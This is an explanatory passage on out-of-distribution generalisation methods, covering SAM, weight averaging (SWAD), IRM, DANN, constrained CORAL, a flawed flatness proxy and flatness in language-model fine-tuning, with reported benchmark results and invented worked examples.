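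Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so each step of SAM uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to w and take a normal training step with the new gradient.

Each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better. For one large convolutional network, it lowered the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

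Those are ID results, and the gains under shift were much less consistent. Compared with the rerun of ordinary training, SAM gained 1.6 points on PACS, 2.1 on VLCS and 2.0 on Office-Home, but lost 4.5 on Terra Incognita. In a separate test on PACS, it raised ID accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4%, but the rise in OOD accuracy, from 85.3% to 85.5%, was not statistically significant.

SWAD averages weights to find flat solutions. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, and the average of many points along the training path should lie closer to the region's centre. SWAD starts averaging when the validation loss first stops improving, includes the weights from every training step after that, and stops when the validation loss has clearly risen. It improved on the rerun baseline on all five data sets, by 1.8 to 3.9 points.

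Cha and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Leaving out a term for the limited amount of data, it is

OOD error ≤ highest training loss within distance γ + average distance between the training domains and the test domain.

On PACS, SWAD also found flatter solutions than SAM and ordinary training did, but this comparison alone does not show that flatness produced the gain.

### Is flatness the reason that SWAD works?

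*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) argues that flatness is not the main reason weight averaging helps under distribution shift. One objection is that the bound on out-of-distribution error adds a flatness term to a separate term for the distance between domains. Extra flatness therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent, so the bound doesn't explain why averaging should be especially useful under shift.

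The experimental objection is stronger. On the artistic images in Office-Home, networks trained with SAM were about as flat as networks made by averaging weights, but less accurate. Combining the two methods produced even flatter networks that were no more accurate than those made by averaging alone. Cha and colleagues had already found that, across all five data sets, SWAD was 66.9% accurate alone and 65.5% accurate with SAM. If flatness caused the gain from averaging, the combination should have been more accurate.

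The paper's alternative explanation is that an average of weights behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. For squared error, the expected OOD error of M models combined in this way is approximately

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

The bias is the error that all the models share on average. The variance measures how much one model's predictions differ between training runs, and the covariance measures how far two models deviate in the same direction. With 20 models and a variance of 1, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.91 if the covariance is 0.9, but to 0.53 if it is 0.5, so averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes.

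This suggests averaging weights from separate training runs, which differ more than weights from a single run. On the artistic images, accuracy was 62.9% for a single network, 65.0% when weights were averaged along one run, and 67.3% when they were averaged across 20 runs. Averaging the predictions of separate networks worked about as well as averaging their weights, as the ensemble explanation implies. SAM made the weights along a run more alike, which could explain why it didn't help.

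Averaging 60 runs reached 68.0% over the five data sets, 1.1 points more than SWAD. Most of this lead came from training the last layer before the rest of the network. Without that step, the average reached 67.1%, only 0.2 points above SWAD, with far more training compute.

These experiments don't rule out a contribution from flatness, because averaging changes both flatness and the variance of the predictions. SAM is a cleaner test because it doesn't average models, and its average gain was only 0.3 points. But SAM can also work in other ways, since it raised OOD accuracy in experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues even though the networks ended up sharper than the baseline.

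If averaging works by reducing variance, it can't remove a mistake that all the models share. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* confirms this on Colored MNIST, where averaging did not correct for the spurious colour.

### Invariance: IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019 to deal with spurious features. The method aims to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. If 95% of waterbirds appear with water in one country and 70% in another, the best way to use the water differs between the countries, but the best way to use the beak may be the same.

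Finding such features exactly is very hard, so the usual version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to ordinary training. Let f be the model's scores and Rₑ the loss in domain e. IRMv1 minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(s × f) at s = 1)²].

The slope shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number s slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that domain. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

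In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation can fail to capture the intended invariance, even on very simple problems. Models trained with it can then generalise worse to new domains than models trained in the ordinary way. They trace the failure to the difference between the full objective and the practical version, which tests only linear changes to the classifier.

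An invented example shows how large that difference can be. Waterbirds are labelled 1 and landbirds −1, the loss is squared error, and the model gives half the photographs in each country a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.6.

| Score | Waterbirds in country 1 | Waterbirds in country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% |

A higher score means a waterbird is more likely in the first country and less likely in the second, so the relation between score and label is not invariant. But the average of score × label equals the average squared score, 0.2, in both countries, so rescaling the scores can't lower the loss in either one, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

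Kamath and colleagues also report that IRM is extremely fragile to sampling and can produce a suboptimal predictor even when it finds the right invariance.

Even the full objective fails if there are too few domains. Suppose a photograph contains two spurious cues, water and reeds. Each cue equals the label times a strength, plus noise with the same distribution in every domain.

| Domain | Strength of water | Strength of reeds | Strength of the sum |
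|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Neither cue is invariant, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training domains, so IRM does not penalise it. Using the sum also lowers the training loss. In the test domain, however, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training domain with strengths of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighted sum of the two cues has the same strength in all three domains.

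*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM needs more training domains than spurious features to be sure of excluding those features. Photographs can contain many spurious features, but DomainBed's data sets have only three to six domains, one of which is the test domain. The paper also shows that a non-linear model can satisfy the IRM objective almost perfectly on the training domains and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on data far from them.

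IRM can work well when the domains do expose the spurious feature, as in the text experiments described in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

The results also depend on how one solves the optimisation problem. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares a penalty method with an augmented Lagrangian method for solving IRMv1. The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. The table shows test loss on three classification tasks. The ideal model does not use the spurious feature.

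| Training | Synthetic task | Coloured digits, version a | Coloured digits, version b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

A model that always gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. With the penalty method, IRMv1 also had this loss on the training data of all three tasks, so it had apparently learned nothing. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly invariant. Its test loss was still lower than that of ordinary training, which produced confidently wrong predictions. Changing the solver brought IRMv1 close to the ideal on the synthetic task but not on the digits, so the solver explains only part of the failure.

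### Small divergence: DANN

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues developed, try to reduce the divergence term in the Ben-David bound. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the features and guesses which domain each image came from. Training minimises

label loss − λ × discriminator loss

over the features, while the discriminator minimises its own loss. If it can do no better than chance, the features have about the same distribution in every domain. When developers have unlabelled OOD images, they can align these with the ID images. In DomainBed, the test domain is unavailable, so DANN only aligns the training domains with each other.

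With training-domain validation, DANN averaged 66.4% accuracy over DomainBed's seven data sets, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. DANN scored 1.3 percentage points higher than ordinary training on VLCS but 2.8 points lower on DomainNet.

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model can fully meet DANN's objective and still perform very badly on OOD data. In their example, each input is a number x, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the ID data and between 1 and 2 in the OOD data. The label is positive if x is between −0.5 and 1.5, so one simple rule classifies both sets perfectly.

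Suppose a network computes the feature z = x + 1 for ID inputs and z = x − 1 for OOD inputs. In both sets, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero and no discriminator can tell the sets apart. But positive examples have z above 0.5 in the ID set and below 0.5 in the OOD set, so any classifier that uses z and correctly labels every ID example will mislabel every OOD example.

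The Ben-David bound still holds here. The divergence has fallen from 1 to 0, but λ, the lowest possible sum of the source and target errors, has risen from 0 to 1. DANN reduces the divergence but does not control λ.

Aligning features also does harm whenever the label proportions differ between the ID and OOD sets. Suppose half the ID birds and 90% of the OOD birds are waterbirds. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, any classifier that uses them predicts "waterbird" equally often in both. Its error rates on the two sets must then add up to at least 40%, the difference between the two proportions, whereas a network without aligned features could classify every bird correctly.

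### Helping without predicting

Despite these failures, a measure that predicts performance poorly across models can still be worth improving in each model. In this invented example, SAM reduces sharpness in networks trained with two different recipes.

| Network | Sharpness | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, ordinary | 10 | 60% |
| Recipe A, SAM | 5 | 62% |
| Recipe B, ordinary | 40 | 70% |
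| Recipe B, SAM | 20 | 72% |

Sharpness puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order, so choosing the flattest network would be a mistake. But SAM improves both recipes by two points. A real case may be similar. Sharpness was almost useless for ranking the networks that Vedantam and colleagues studied, which included networks for PACS and VLCS, but SWAD raised accuracy on both data sets. Only comparing training with and without the method can show whether it helps, and a further experiment is needed to show whether the measure is the reason.

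A sound objective can also fail because it is hard to optimise. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) splits OOD error into ID error plus the increase from ID to OOD data. A penalty may reduce the increase but make the training loss so hard to minimise that ID error rises by more. The paper cites results from WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, where CORAL had a smaller drop from ID to OOD performance than ordinary training on seven of nine data sets, but worse OOD performance on seven of nine.

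The proposed remedy is to reduce the penalty only in ways that don't interfere with the training loss. At step t, an update may differ from the one for the training loss by at most D/√t, where D is a constant, so the penalty has a lot of influence early in training and almost none at the end. In practice, the method keeps the size of each weight's ordinary update and changes only whether its direction is reversed.

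The table shows OOD performance on seven WILDS data sets. The metrics differ, but higher is always better.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CORAL | CORAL with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| FMoW | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Py150 (computer code) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
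| PovertyMap (satellite images) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The constraint improved CORAL on all seven data sets, and CORAL then beat ordinary training on five of them. The paper's text reports six, but ordinary training did slightly better on Amazon. Several of CORAL's leads, including the one on Camelyon17, are within the variation between runs.

Much of the improvement over plain CORAL came from better ID performance. On four of the seven data sets, the drop from ID to OOD performance was larger with the constraint. But the penalty seems to have helped too. On FMoW, constrained CORAL was worse than ordinary training on ID data (56.0 against 58.3) but better on OOD data, so its OOD advantage must come from a smaller drop.

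With the constraint, one pass through the data took between 1.6 and 4.6 times as long, so Sener and Koltun gave their method fewer passes. They also say that the constraint doesn't suit problems in which a spurious feature improves ID performance. Ignoring the feature then requires a higher training loss, which the constraint rules out.

### A flatness proxy that changes when the model does not

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026), the measure itself is the problem. Researchers had used an estimate of flatness as a training target, to test whether flatness causes generalisation. For an image with features h and predicted probabilities p, and a last layer with weights W, the estimate is

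‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²).

A higher estimate is meant to indicate a sharper solution. But adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same while ‖W‖² changes. For example, with a single feature equal to 1, class weights of 1 and −1 give the same probabilities as weights of 11 and 9, but the estimate is 101 times as large for the second pair.

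A training step on this estimate can therefore make two models with the same predictions diverge. Opazo made 45 pairs of models in which both models gave the same predictions, but the estimate for one was 100 times the estimate for the other. After one step, the two models in every pair made different predictions. For the five pairs of complete CIFAR-10 networks, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. When the weights' average over the classes was subtracted before computing the estimate, the two models in each pair still made the same predictions after the step.

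The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In networks trained normally, the estimate was only 10 to 12% above its corrected value at first, and the difference shrank during training. Writing the same classifier in another standard form doubles the estimate on average.

In longer runs on CIFAR-10, training that rewarded a higher estimate, which should have led away from flatness, lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser's settings as scheduled. The drop may reflect a loss of flatness, but the reward also encourages the shared part of the weights to grow, which is unrelated to the model's predictions. That part grew out of control in all five runs of a related set. The corrected estimate gave mixed results, so it remains unclear whether flatness was responsible. The test images were in-distribution, so these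 runs did not measure out-of-distribution performance.

### Flatness in language models

Several groups have applied SAM to language models. In *EFlat-LoRA*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. They report an average improvement of 1.0% over plain LoRA on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, but a gain on such a benchmark is weak evidence of better performance under distribution shift.

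Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, used SAM in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This training tends to improve the model's first answer but reduce the variety of its answers, so the model may no longer find a rare correct answer even in many attempts. Kim and colleagues hoped that flatter solutions would preserve this variety.

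They trained two small models on mathematics problems with three common algorithms, applying a modified version of SAM at every tenth step. They then measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. This share rose in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, while accuracy on a single attempt fell by at most 0.4 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with GRPO, the share rose from 64.8% to 67.3%.

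The gains are uncertain because each figure averages three runs and the 95% intervals overlap in all six comparisons. The average also gives a 30-problem test the same weight as one with 500 problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, the score on the 500-problem test fell from 72.7% to 72.5%, and more than half of the average gain came from a single 30-problem test. All the tests used mathematics problems like those in training, so the results do not show what happens under a larger shift.

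Some evidence suggests that flatness contributed. Adding small random changes to the weights raised the loss by 0.443 after ordinary GRPO, but only by 0.060 after the modified training. Rare correct answers also kept more of their probability after the modified training. But that training changed several things at once, and the results for its individual parts don't fit a simple effect of flatness.

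| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.2% | 63.1% |
| With plain SAM | 9.8% | 64.6% |
| With SAM, radius shrinking over time | 13.8% | 65.5% |
| With SAM, smaller radius when few answers are correct | 15.5% | 65.8% |
| With SAM and centred gradients | 11.6% | 64.7% |
| With all the changes | 15.0% | 67.5% |

Plain SAM lowered the single-attempt score by 5.4 points. The two most useful changes both reduced the radius, which weakens SAM. Kim and colleagues don't report how flat the solutions of these intermediate versions were, so it's unclear whether flatter models kept more variety.

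Centring the gradients, which means subtracting their average, doesn't require SAM, but no run tested centring alone. Another possibility is that SAM only kept the model closer to its starting point, where answers were more varied. In a programming test, the model given the modified training fell between the original model and the GRPO-trained one on both scores, as this explanation predicts. But in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved more problems in 256 attempts after the modified training than before any reinforcement learning, so staying close to the original model can't be the whole explanation.
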